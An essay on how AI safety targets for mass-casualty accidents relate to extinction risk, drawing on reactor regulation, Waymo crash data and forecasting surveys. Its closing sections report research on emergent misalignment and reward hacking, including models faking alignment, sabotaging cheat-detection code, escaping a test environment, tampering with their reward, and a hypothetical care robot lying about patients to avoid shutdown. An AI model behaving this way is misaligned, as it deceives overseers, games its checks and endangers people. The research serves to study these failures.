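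A stand-in tracks the real goal when the harm has to pass through the stand-in event, when engineers know roughly how often the event leads to the harm, and when no important harm lies outside both. Core damage meets the first two conditions well, at least for radiation deaths from a reactor accident. A target for mass deaths from AI could likewise stand in for extinction if extinction usually came through smaller disasters, or from the same faults, and if somebody knew the ratio between the two. Reactor engineers have a figure of about one in ten for containment failure, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

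Regulators can also let companies choose the measure. Under Part 53, a new set of US licensing rules for reactors, applicants propose their own comprehensive risk measures and objectives, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). They must still show how the design and their controls protect the public. AI developers can similarly choose their own tests, but they lack a mature method for estimating the risk.

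### Why AI developers test abilities instead of risk

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent needs much stronger protection against misuse. Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used in training, such as the 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53. Koessler and colleagues think compute is too crude a measure of danger to decide whether a company may release a model, but useful as a first filter for choosing which models to examine.

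They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. For example, suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model enables a chemical attack that kills more than 50 people. Its analysts estimate that two groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack, and that each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success with its help. The yearly risk would be 1 in 500, twenty times the limit. Safeguards that stopped 19 out of 20 attempts would reduce the risk to the limit. The developer could therefore set a capability threshold at that level of chemical ability and require safeguards at least that effective for any model that reaches it.

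Every number in the example is hard to obtain. The developer can test its model's knowledge of chemistry, but it cannot measure how many groups want to commit mass murder, and if there were 20 instead of two, the safeguards would be ten times too weak. Koessler and colleagues argue that such estimates are unreliable because there are few past incidents to learn from and researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. The necessary information is also split between governments, which have intelligence about attackers, and companies, which have information about models. Developers rely on capability thresholds mainly because tests of ability are much less uncertain than estimates of risk.

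Capability thresholds are convenient, but Koessler and colleagues found that developers setting them seemed to consider mostly whether a model could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely it was to do so. That can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. Thresholds for different dangers can also unintentionally permit very different amounts of risk. A company that had set risk thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units could notice and correct the mismatch.

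Risk thresholds also discourage a company from deciding, after it has seen the estimate, that the risk was acceptable. But they give the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that outside assessors could estimate separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no one person can steer the total. They conclude that for now risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. That seems right, since an estimate uncertain by a factor of 100 or more is too imprecise for a strict rule, though it may still show that a safeguard is far from adequate.

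Despite this advice, developers of the most capable models still mostly use capability thresholds in place of limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). Some link their thresholds to general descriptions of harm, but these descriptions mainly establish that the harm is possible. Researchers have proposed alternatives, including numerical tiers of risk and models that trace a scenario from a capability to a number of deaths. Some of this work adapts methods from nuclear power and aviation. The paper still lists as an open problem how to define acceptable risk so that it is meaningfully connected to harm.

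They also describe a growing reliance on "marginal risk", the extra risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline keeps rising, the total risk can grow without any single release looking dangerous. Suppose each new model adds 5 per cent to the risk from the one before. After 20 releases the risk would be more than two and a half times as high, although every developer could truthfully say its own model had made little difference.

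Capability tests also miss harms that do not depend on what one model can do, such as people gradually handing over decisions to many ordinary AI systems.

### What a clean record proves

People can test some targets without a model of how accidents happen, by running the system and counting its failures. But rare failures take a very long time to count, and there is a simple rule for how long.

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. If we observe n runs without a failure, we can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that makes this chance less than 5 per cent. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n. Three hundred runs without a failure therefore rule out a failure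 rate above about 1 per cent, but not a rate of one in a thousand.

By this rule, the usual safety targets would take very long to demonstrate by testing alone. To show one failure per billion flight-hours, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure. Showing that a chemical works meets HSE's limit would take 15,000 years without an accident, or 150 years at each of 100 identical sites. Manufacturers instead argue from the design. If an aircraft has two independent control systems, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can test each system to the 100,000-hour standard and calculate the combined rate by multiplication, but the result is wrong if one fault can disable both systems.

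The 3/n rule applies only if the runs resemble real use and the system stays the same throughout. A developer that replaces its model every few months has to start again with each new model, unless it can show that the old record still applies. A capable AI system might also behave differently in a test than in real use.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best example of an AI system with a safety record long enough to analyse in this way. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American policy research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. The 3/n rule gives the same answer, since human drivers would average about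 three deaths over that distance. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before putting their cars on sale.

Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven almost exactly that distance, counting miles both with passengers and between trips. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, including 50 million since the end of March. The total has probably passed 275 million since June.

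The record is not free of deaths, however. *Data* (2026), a news report on Waymo's cars in Phoenix, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road, and was hit and killed by another car. It is debatable whether that death should count against Waymo, but the simple rule applies only when there have been no deaths. With one death, the 3 in 3/n becomes about 4.7, and the distance needed to match the human rate rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

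Less severe crashes are common enough to measure. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer. That implies about 185 crashes instead of more than 1,000, a difference far too large to be luck. Waymo's cars also had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, or 55 fewer, which implies about three instead of 58. That difference is still convincing, but three crashes are too few to give a precise rate.

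Waymo produced these figures itself, and they depend on how it estimates what human drivers would have done. It adjusts the human injury figures by 32 per cent because people often fail to report minor crashes. The comparison covers only city streets. Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction zones.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, independently studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The IIHS counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22 per cent of the 736 automated-vehicle reports it reviewed. Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent than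 for human drivers, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that the results varied between cities, from 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS could calculate this only because Waymo volunteers its mileage. Other companies are not required to disclose theirs, so outsiders cannot work out their crash rates. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers is now strong for injuries in the places where they drive, but it is much weaker for deaths and does not cover other companies' cars.

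### An event that can happen only once

The Waymo figures are informative because crashes happen often enough to count and people survive to count them. Nobody could record human extinction, so the record would contain no events however great the danger had been. People have used capable chatbots widely for about four years, and humanity has not gone extinct. If each year were an independent trial, the exact version of the rule would put the upper limit on the yearly risk at about 53 per cent. Even that limit is too low, because anyone doing the calculation must live in a world where extinction has not happened.

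A claim that AI will not cause extinction therefore has to rest on an account of how extinction could happen and what would prevent it. Nuclear regulators require something similar for accidents too serious to learn from by experience. ONR expects operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" any sequence of events that could lead to a large or early release of radiation. Operators can show either that the sequence is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, that several independent barriers make it extremely unlikely. For a weak AI system, showing impossibility may be enough, since a program that only reads railway signals could not cause extinction. The developer of a much more capable system would have to rely on barriers, and show that the system could not defeat them all in the same way.

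Reactor engineers have a large advantage over AI researchers because they understand the physics, can test pumps and valves thousands of times, and can check their models against the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. AI researchers can collect some evidence of the same kind by counting how often AI models deceive their users or get past their controls. Those rates can support a conclusion about extinction only if researchers can also explain how such small failures would, or would not, lead to everyone's death.

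## How much preventing mass deaths lowers the chance of extinction

A guarantee that no AI system will ever accidentally kill more than 50 people would rule out accidental extinction from AI, because an accident that killed everyone would kill more than 50 people. It would also cover a system that killed everyone in pursuit of its own goal, because the broad definition of an accident includes that case.

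Nobody can give such a guarantee, because it would have to cover every AI system in the world, in every use, for as long as people build them. Real milestones cover only particular systems, uses and periods. Proving that a railway's signalling software is safe shows nothing about an AI company's newest model, and a target of no accident with 60 or more deaths this decade doesn't cover later decades. Humanity could still be killed by a system that the milestone never covered, or by one built years after the target period ended.

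Even a full guarantee against mass deaths from AI accidents would leave some existential catastrophes possible. Somebody could use an AI system to kill on purpose, competing governments could stumble into a war, or people could lose control of their future without anyone dying.

A weaker version of the guarantee works for probabilities. Every accidental extinction is also an accident with more than 50 deaths, so the chance of accidental extinction can't be higher than the chance of such an accident. If engineers cut the chance of such an accident anywhere in the world this century to 1 in 1,000, the chance of accidental extinction this century would be at most 1 in 1,000. That upper limit is currently very high. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert on its panel gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would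 cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. That figure includes deliberate attacks and purely financial damage, so it overstates the chance of a deadly accident. But even an upper limit of 30 per cent would give us almost no information about the chance of extinction, and lowering the limit would not necessarily lower that chance.

### Disasters and direct routes

To work out how much a partial milestone helps, one can split the risk into two parts. Sienicki and Sienicki do this in their 2026 analysis of how AI systems could fail. Adapted to the question here, their formula is:

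chance of existential catastrophe = (chance of a disaster × chance that the disaster becomes permanent) + chance of a direct route

- A disaster is an AI-caused event that kills many people but begins at a scale that humanity could survive.
- A disaster becomes permanent if it ends in an existential catastrophe.
- A direct route is any way of reaching an existential catastrophe with no such disaster first. A superintelligence might kill everyone in one sudden attack, or people might gradually hand over control without anyone dying.

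Sienicki and Sienicki use a much higher threshold for a disaster, a "civilization-scale" catastrophe. Under their definition, a sudden attack that killed everyone would count as a disaster with no chance of recovery, and the direct route would consist mainly of gradual loss of control. The formula follows from the rules of probability whatever the threshold. They put no numbers into it, and they warn that it is an accounting method and does not show that one event causes another.

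The warning matters a great deal when the death threshold for a disaster is low. If 50-death AI disasters are as likely as the expert panel believes, most futures that end in extinction would include one, perhaps decades earlier and unrelated to the extinction. Preventing that disaster would not prevent the extinction. For the formula to be useful in deciding what to prevent, "becomes permanent" has to mean that the existential catastrophe results from the disaster, and unrelated catastrophes have to be counted under the direct route.

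Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster this century is 10 per cent, that 5 per cent of disasters end in extinction, and that the chance of extinction by a direct route is 2 per cent. Disasters then contribute 10% × 5% = 0.5 per cent, and the total risk of extinction is 2.5 per cent. If engineers halve the chance of a disaster, the contribution from disasters falls to 0.25 per cent and the total falls to 2.25 per cent, a reduction of one-tenth. But if the chance of extinction by the direct route is only 0.1 per cent, halving the chance of a disaster lowers the total from 0.6 per cent to 0.35 per cent, a reduction of about 42 per cent.

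In both cases the chance of extinction falls by a quarter of a percentage point, or 1 in 400. With eight billion lives at stake, that would save 20 million lives on average, not counting future generations. How this compares with other work depends on how likely extinction by the direct route is. If the chance is 2 per cent, reducing it by one-eighth would lower the chance of extinction as much as halving all disasters. If it is 0.1 per cent, eliminating it would achieve less than half as much.

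The calculation assumes that the disasters engineers prevent are as likely to lead to extinction as the ones they miss, which may well be wrong. The easiest disasters to prevent are probably ordinary malfunctions that would have killed a few hundred people and gone no further. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a disaster, and five of those 100 end in extinction. If engineers prevent 50 disasters, all of them ordinary malfunctions, five of the remaining 50 still end in extinction. The share of disasters that end in extinction rises from 5 to 10 per cent, but the total risk of extinction stays at five in 1,000.

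If the engineers instead prevent 49 recoverable disasters and one that would have caused extinction, four of the remaining 50 would cause extinction. The share that cause extinction has still risen, to 8 per cent, but extinction is now less likely. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the remaining disasters can become worse on average while the overall risk falls, so anyone judging a safety programme should look at the overall risk.

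A figure of 5 per cent is also far too high for small disasters. The chance that a rail collision with 60 deaths leads to human extinction is practically nil. The figure is plausible only for disasters that kill a sizeable part of humanity, because a lower threshold includes many more disasters, a smaller share of which could lead to extinction. Preventing accidents with 60 deaths might do nothing to prevent the much larger ones. The calculation also assumes that the chance of extinction by the direct route stays the same. Preventing disasters might lower that chance if small and large failures have a common cause, or raise it if having fewer disasters made people careless.

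### Prevention, response and resilience

People can also lower the chance that a disaster becomes permanent. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps a catastrophe from growing into a global one. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Resilience is partly accidental, because some people happen to be out of contact for months at a time and some have several years' worth of stored food.

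For any one risk, they write the chance of extinction as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. If c is 10 per cent, g is 10 per cent and e is 50 per cent, p is 0.5 per cent, the same as the contribution from disasters in the example above. In this scheme, a direct route is one where response and resilience achieve nothing, so g and e are both close to 1 and p is about the same as c.

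Halving any of the three factors halves p. Cutting c from 10 to 5 per cent therefore helps exactly as much as cutting e from 50 to 25 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that people should ask which factor they can halve most often. A factor that is already near 100 per cent may be very hard to halve. For example, little could keep the damage local once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food. For most risks, they recommend dividing a large enough budget among all three layers, because each becomes more expensive to improve after the cheap measures are in place.

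Mass-harm engineering mostly strengthens prevention. Testing, backup systems and limits on what a model may do lower c. Some of it also helps with response, because an operator who watches a system closely and can switch it off quickly may contain a failure. Reporting rules, such as California's 15-day deadline, help people learn from a failure but are too slow to stop one that spreads in minutes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting damage early, keeping plans ready, and making sure the disaster can't disable the plan. A plan for power cuts fails this test, in their example, if people can read it only on a computer.

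Accident engineering, such as designing better braking systems, does almost nothing for resilience because it doesn't add food stores or shelters. No AI safety law requires anyone to add them either. Researchers disagree about how much new shelters would help, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues applied their scheme to an AI system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They classed its origin as "unseen", meaning that the few people involved did not know the harm was possible. It would spread through a small number of large steps, leaving few chances to respond. Because it would be trying to reach everyone, it could anticipate the survivors' plans and defeat them. Both g and e would be high for such a system, so nearly all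 the protection would have to come from prevention. Accident engineers are good at prevention, but their methods work best on failures they have foreseen. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that general safety norms for accidents also reduce unseen risks, though they don't say by how much.

Their formula treats the layers as separate, but they acknowledge that one layer can help or harm another. A global catastrophe can kill people and also weaken the defences against the next one. They compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, when two planes collided on a runway. After a terrorist attack at another airport, so many planes had been diverted to this one that they blocked the usual taxi routes, and crews had to taxi on the runway. Neither event alone would have caused the collision. If disasters combine like this, preventing one lowers the chance of extinction by more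 than the chance that it would have ended in extinction by itself.

### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. The decisive type is the usual view, in which an existential catastrophe is one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence. In the accumulative type, many smaller harms from AI weaken institutions, markets and public trust over the years, until a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a major effect.

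The argument is based on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance begins in one place, such as an error in one AI model, and spreads to other systems that rely on that model's output. Feedback then makes it larger. For example, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance. Eventually the gradual build-up pushes the whole system past a threshold, and it changes suddenly.

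Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Faked media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new jobs have not appeared in large numbers. Society could survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it much less able to cope with another shock.

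Preventing disasters would reduce the risk of collapse by a larger proportion if their damage accumulated, as a second illustrative calculation shows. Suppose ten disasters strike in a century. If society recovers fully after each, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a permanent collapse, the chance of collapse over the century is about 10 per cent. Preventing five of the ten halves it to about 5 per cent. Now suppose society does not recover, and the chance rises by one percentage point each time, from 1 per cent for the first disaster to 10 per cent for the tenth. The chance of collapse over the century is then about 43 per cent, and preventing five of the disasters cuts it by about two-thirds, to 14 per cent.

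The accumulative view therefore seems to give a strong reason to prevent mass harm, but the larger benefit applies only to disasters that do lasting damage. After a rail crash that kills 60 people, a country can repair the signals and be no more fragile the next year. Kasirzadeh mainly describes manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, unemployment and the loss of rights, and most of these harms would not appear in a death count. A target for preventing mass deaths would help more against the final shock than against these harms, if that shock were an AI accident and not a war or a financial crisis.

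Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely the accumulative route is and leaves open where the threshold for collapse lies. Sienicki and Sienicki add that feedback can dampen a disturbance, and that spare capacity, independent suppliers and emergency procedures can stop it from spreading. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that the overall trend is downward. Whether AI is making societies more fragile overall is an empirical question that a thought experiment can't answer. Even if it is, a collapse would have to reach everyone to cause extinction.

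### What forecasters expect

The best-known attempt to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe and AI extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. They made individual forecasts, argued in teams, and could win prizes for good explanations. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and AI extinction as AI reducing the population below 5,000. An outcome with a few thousand survivors would therefore still count as extinction.

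| Forecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 (median) | AI extinction by 2100 (median) | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| About 30 AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| 16 superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts | 1.82% | 0.088% | 5% |
| 5 AI experts who best predicted other people's forecasts | 3% | 0.24% | 8% |

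The last column divides one group median by another, so it is only a rough guide to the typical person's view. The last two rows cover the top fifth of each group on "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting others' forecasts. The institute used it because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it. These forecasters may be more accurate, or may just know their colleagues well. Five people is also a very small sample.

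Still, the two full groups agree more about the share of AI catastrophes that would end in near-total extinction than about how likely catastrophe or extinction is. The experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', but both groups' figures imply a share of roughly a fifth. That is high compared with other dangers. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074 per cent chance of causing extinction, which implies that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction. Their AI forecasts imply about one in six. They apparently thought that an AI capable of killing 800 million people would be more likely than a nuclear war to kill nearly everyone else.

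A high share does not show how much good it would do to prevent smaller disasters, because a forecaster would give a high share whether they expected extinction to come suddenly from a superintelligence or from a growing disaster that people fail to contain. The forecasters were not asked which route they had in mind, so the tournament's results can't supply the split between disasters and direct routes that the illustrative calculation depended on.

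AI experts' median forecasts of the chance of human extinction from AI were 0.02 per cent by 2030, 1.1 per cent by 2050 and 3 per cent by 2100. Taken at face value, these figures imply that less than 1 per cent of this century's risk comes before 2030. A perfect safety record for the rest of this decade would directly remove hardly any of the risk, although it might help by teaching engineers something useful for later systems.

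These figures are old because forecasters stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent when forecasters assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The experts' estimate rose from 2 to 6 per cent.

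Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's mind in four months of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, so their record gives no clear reason to trust one group's forecasts for 2100 over the other's.

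Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute's newer panel asked about both small and large disasters. Experts gave a 62 per cent chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and thought that if it happened, it was as likely as not to happen by 2035. Superforecasters put the chance by 2050 at 70 per cent, and members of the public put it at 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from transport accidents or deliberate attacks.

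The Forecasting Research Institute asked for separate forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity, depending on how fast AI advances. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gave a 1 per cent chance by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert gave 5 and 10 per cent. Even with rapid progress, experts thought the small event about twelve times as likely by 2050 as the catastrophe. They expect most small disasters to stay small, so preventing a typical one may not do much to prevent the largest. The institute published no forecast of extinction from this survey, so the 2022 tournament remains its main evidence on the step from catastrophe to extinction.

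Other figures for that step vary widely. Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, asked in its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95 per cent or more. The community's forecast was 57 per cent when 230 people had answered and 30 per cent when 309 had. Because the forecast nearly halved without any catastrophe having happened, it is a poor basis for deciding how to divide a budget.

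MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results within five years. That sounds far more alarming than the tournament's forecasts for 2030, partly because "catastrophic" in the MIT survey could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. A very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would count.

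In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group ended with a median estimate of a 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12 per cent. Their estimates were much closer for AI causing severe harm at some point in the next thousand years, at 40 and 30 per cent. Severe harm included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. One of their main disagreements was whether it would remain difficult for an advanced AI to kill every living person, and the value of resilience depends on the answer. The sceptics also expected society to respond more adequately to the danger.

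In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would change forecasters' minds. They interviewed 24 people, turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions, and asked eight superforecasters how each outcome would affect their estimate of AI extinction by 2100. In a comparison of 23 of the questions, including ten popular ones from forecasting websites, the most informative was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. For the superforecasters, the answer to that question was about 6 per cent as informative as knowing for certain whether extinction would happen, and nearly twice as informative as the answer to the next question.

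Eight people are too few to settle anything, but their answer suggests that mass deaths matter to forecasters partly because of how people respond to them. Their answer doesn't show whether the deaths would make extinction more likely or would only be a sign that it was already likely. If a deadly AI accident is mainly a sign of deeper faults in how people build these systems, preventing it lowers the chance of extinction only if the same work corrects those faults.

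## Whether small and large failures have the same causes

People who expect ordinary AI safety work to help prevent extinction often think that one underlying fault can produce both small and large failures. Rohin Shah made this argument in a 2019 online discussion. He wrote that before any failure that threatened humanity, people would see less catastrophic ones "for the same underlying reason", and would notice, understand and fix the problem.

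Around the same time, Shah imagined a care robot that falsely reports that all its patients are well so that nobody switches it off. A patient dies, and investigators discover that the reports were false. The care home could respond by having a nurse check every patient, which would prevent further deaths there but leave the robot as ready to deceive people as before. Or the developers could find out why their training produced a deceptive robot, and change the training. Only the change in training would help with a much more capable system built in the same way.

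Shah expected people to disagree about whether developers would fix such faults or only apply a "bandaid". He accepted that AI researchers often patched over problems, but thought they did so only when the results did not immediately matter. A critic responded by citing the 2018 Uber crash. Uber's engineers had worried that the car would brake too readily, so they made the software wait one second before braking in an emergency. The software could not reliably tell real hazards from false alarms, and the delay only covered up that fault. Other critics expected the worst faults to appear only in far stronger systems, in which case there would be no smaller failures to learn from.

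### Heinrich's accident ratio

Safety engineers have argued about a similar claim for almost a century. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers, wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Many safety managers concluded that a company could prevent deaths by reducing small accidents. By this reasoning, a factory that halved its harmless accidents should also halve its major injuries.

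The ratio does not justify that conclusion, because it shows only how often each kind of accident happens, not why. Suppose an office has hundreds of paper cuts a year and an old boiler in the basement. Buying everyone gloves would greatly improve the injury figures but would not make the boiler any less likely to explode.

Fred Manuele, an American safety engineer and Heinrich's most persistent critic, reported that nobody could find the records behind the ratio, and that Heinrich's description of the accidents it covered changed between editions of his book. He also pointed out that between 1999 and 2003, the number of American workers' compensation claims below $2,000 fell by about a third, while the number above $50,000 fell by only about 7 per cent. If small and large accidents had the same causes in the same proportions, the two numbers should have fallen by about the same percentage.

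In 2000 Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared American airlines and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had no higher risk of passenger deaths, and if anything a lower one. The comparison is weak because fatal crashes were so rare. Still, an airline may have many recorded incidents simply because its staff report them.

Small accidents can still be informative. If a builder drops a hammer from a scaffold and it lands a metre from somebody, the accident is almost the same as a fatal one. Such a near miss is good evidence about the risk of death from falling tools, but poor evidence about the risk that the scaffold will collapse.

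### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid overflowed and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 workers and injuring 180. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, the refinery's injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history, at about a third of the industry average. Three people died in major accidents there that year, but three deaths hardly affect an injury rate.

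At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine safety at its five American refineries. In its January 2007 report, the panel distinguished personal safety, which covers falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety, and had wrongly taken improving rates as a sign that the risk of a major accident was under control. The panel found that people at all five refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice. It recommended that BP develop separate measures for process safety.

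Texas City also had warnings. The Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent stack had released flammable vapour eight times between 1994 and 2004. These smaller failures came from the same outdated equipment as the disaster, and the refinery's managers never replaced it with a safer design. So Shah's first step held in this case.

For AI, a misread sensor or a wrong answer is probably the equivalent of a cut hand. An AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) that deceives its operators or gets around its controls without doing much damage is the equivalent of a vapour release. A company could make its models far more reliable on everyday tasks, as BP reduced everyday injuries, and learn very little about whether those models might escape its control.

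### Experiments that spread a small fault

AI researchers can test the common-cause claim more directly than refinery engineers, because they can give a model a small fault on purpose and then look for larger ones. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported such an experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They trained it further on 6,000 coding exercises whose sample answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code.

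The retrained model gave harmful or malicious answers, including that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of 48 questions, the retrained model's rate was about 6 per cent. The researchers called the effect "emergent misalignment".

Betley and colleagues also trained copies of the model on the same flawed code, but with a request explaining that the user needed it for a class on computer security. Those copies behaved almost normally outside coding, so the flaws by themselves cannot have caused the wider misbehaviour. The researchers suspected that the intention implied by the examples made the difference, because an assistant that secretly gives someone unsafe code is harming that person.

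In June 2025 researchers at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on subtly wrong advice in areas such as health and car maintenance. They found that a pattern of activity associated with morally dubious characters in the text the models had learned from had grown stronger in the misaligned models. Suppressing this pattern reduced the bad behaviour. This is about as close as anyone has come to identifying a single cause of many kinds of misconduct in a model. Further training on only about 120 examples of secure code also removed nearly all of the effect.

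These results support the common-cause claim, and the easy repair supports the more optimistic half of Shah's argument. But the researchers had created the fault themselves and knew what to correct. Repair is much harder for a developer who doesn't know why a model is misbehaving.

Developers are more likely to create a fault by accident through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Models sometimes learn to earn the reward without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test that checks their work. Researchers call this reward hacking. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether it leads to other kinds of misbehavior. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training system that they knew could be cheated on. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent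 Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, models that discovered the cheats went on to misbehave in unrelated ways.

When MacDiarmid's team asked the model simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its answers. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it deliberately weakened the code about 12 per cent of the time. They had trained it only on tasks that allowed cheating, so these rates are probably higher than normal training would produce.

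Three measures reduced the effect: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The third cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases. This agrees with Betley's result for the security class. It also complicates the common-cause claim, because the cheating continued almost unchanged while most of the larger faults disappeared. Cheating seems to lead to worse conduct mainly when training rewards it while treating it as forbidden.

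In August 2026 Anthropic repeated the test on a larger scale. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy an automated grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The model did not behave as badly before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

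*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the research post on the experiment, reports no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond its current task. MacDiarmid's model did sabotage research code, but it had also read documents about cheating and gone through different training, so the two results are hard to compare. Most accounts of how AI could cause extinction involve a system with lasting goals of its own. A model that will do serious harm for a high score on one task fits only part of that description, though it could still kill people if the task were dangerous enough.

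### Repairs that hide a fault

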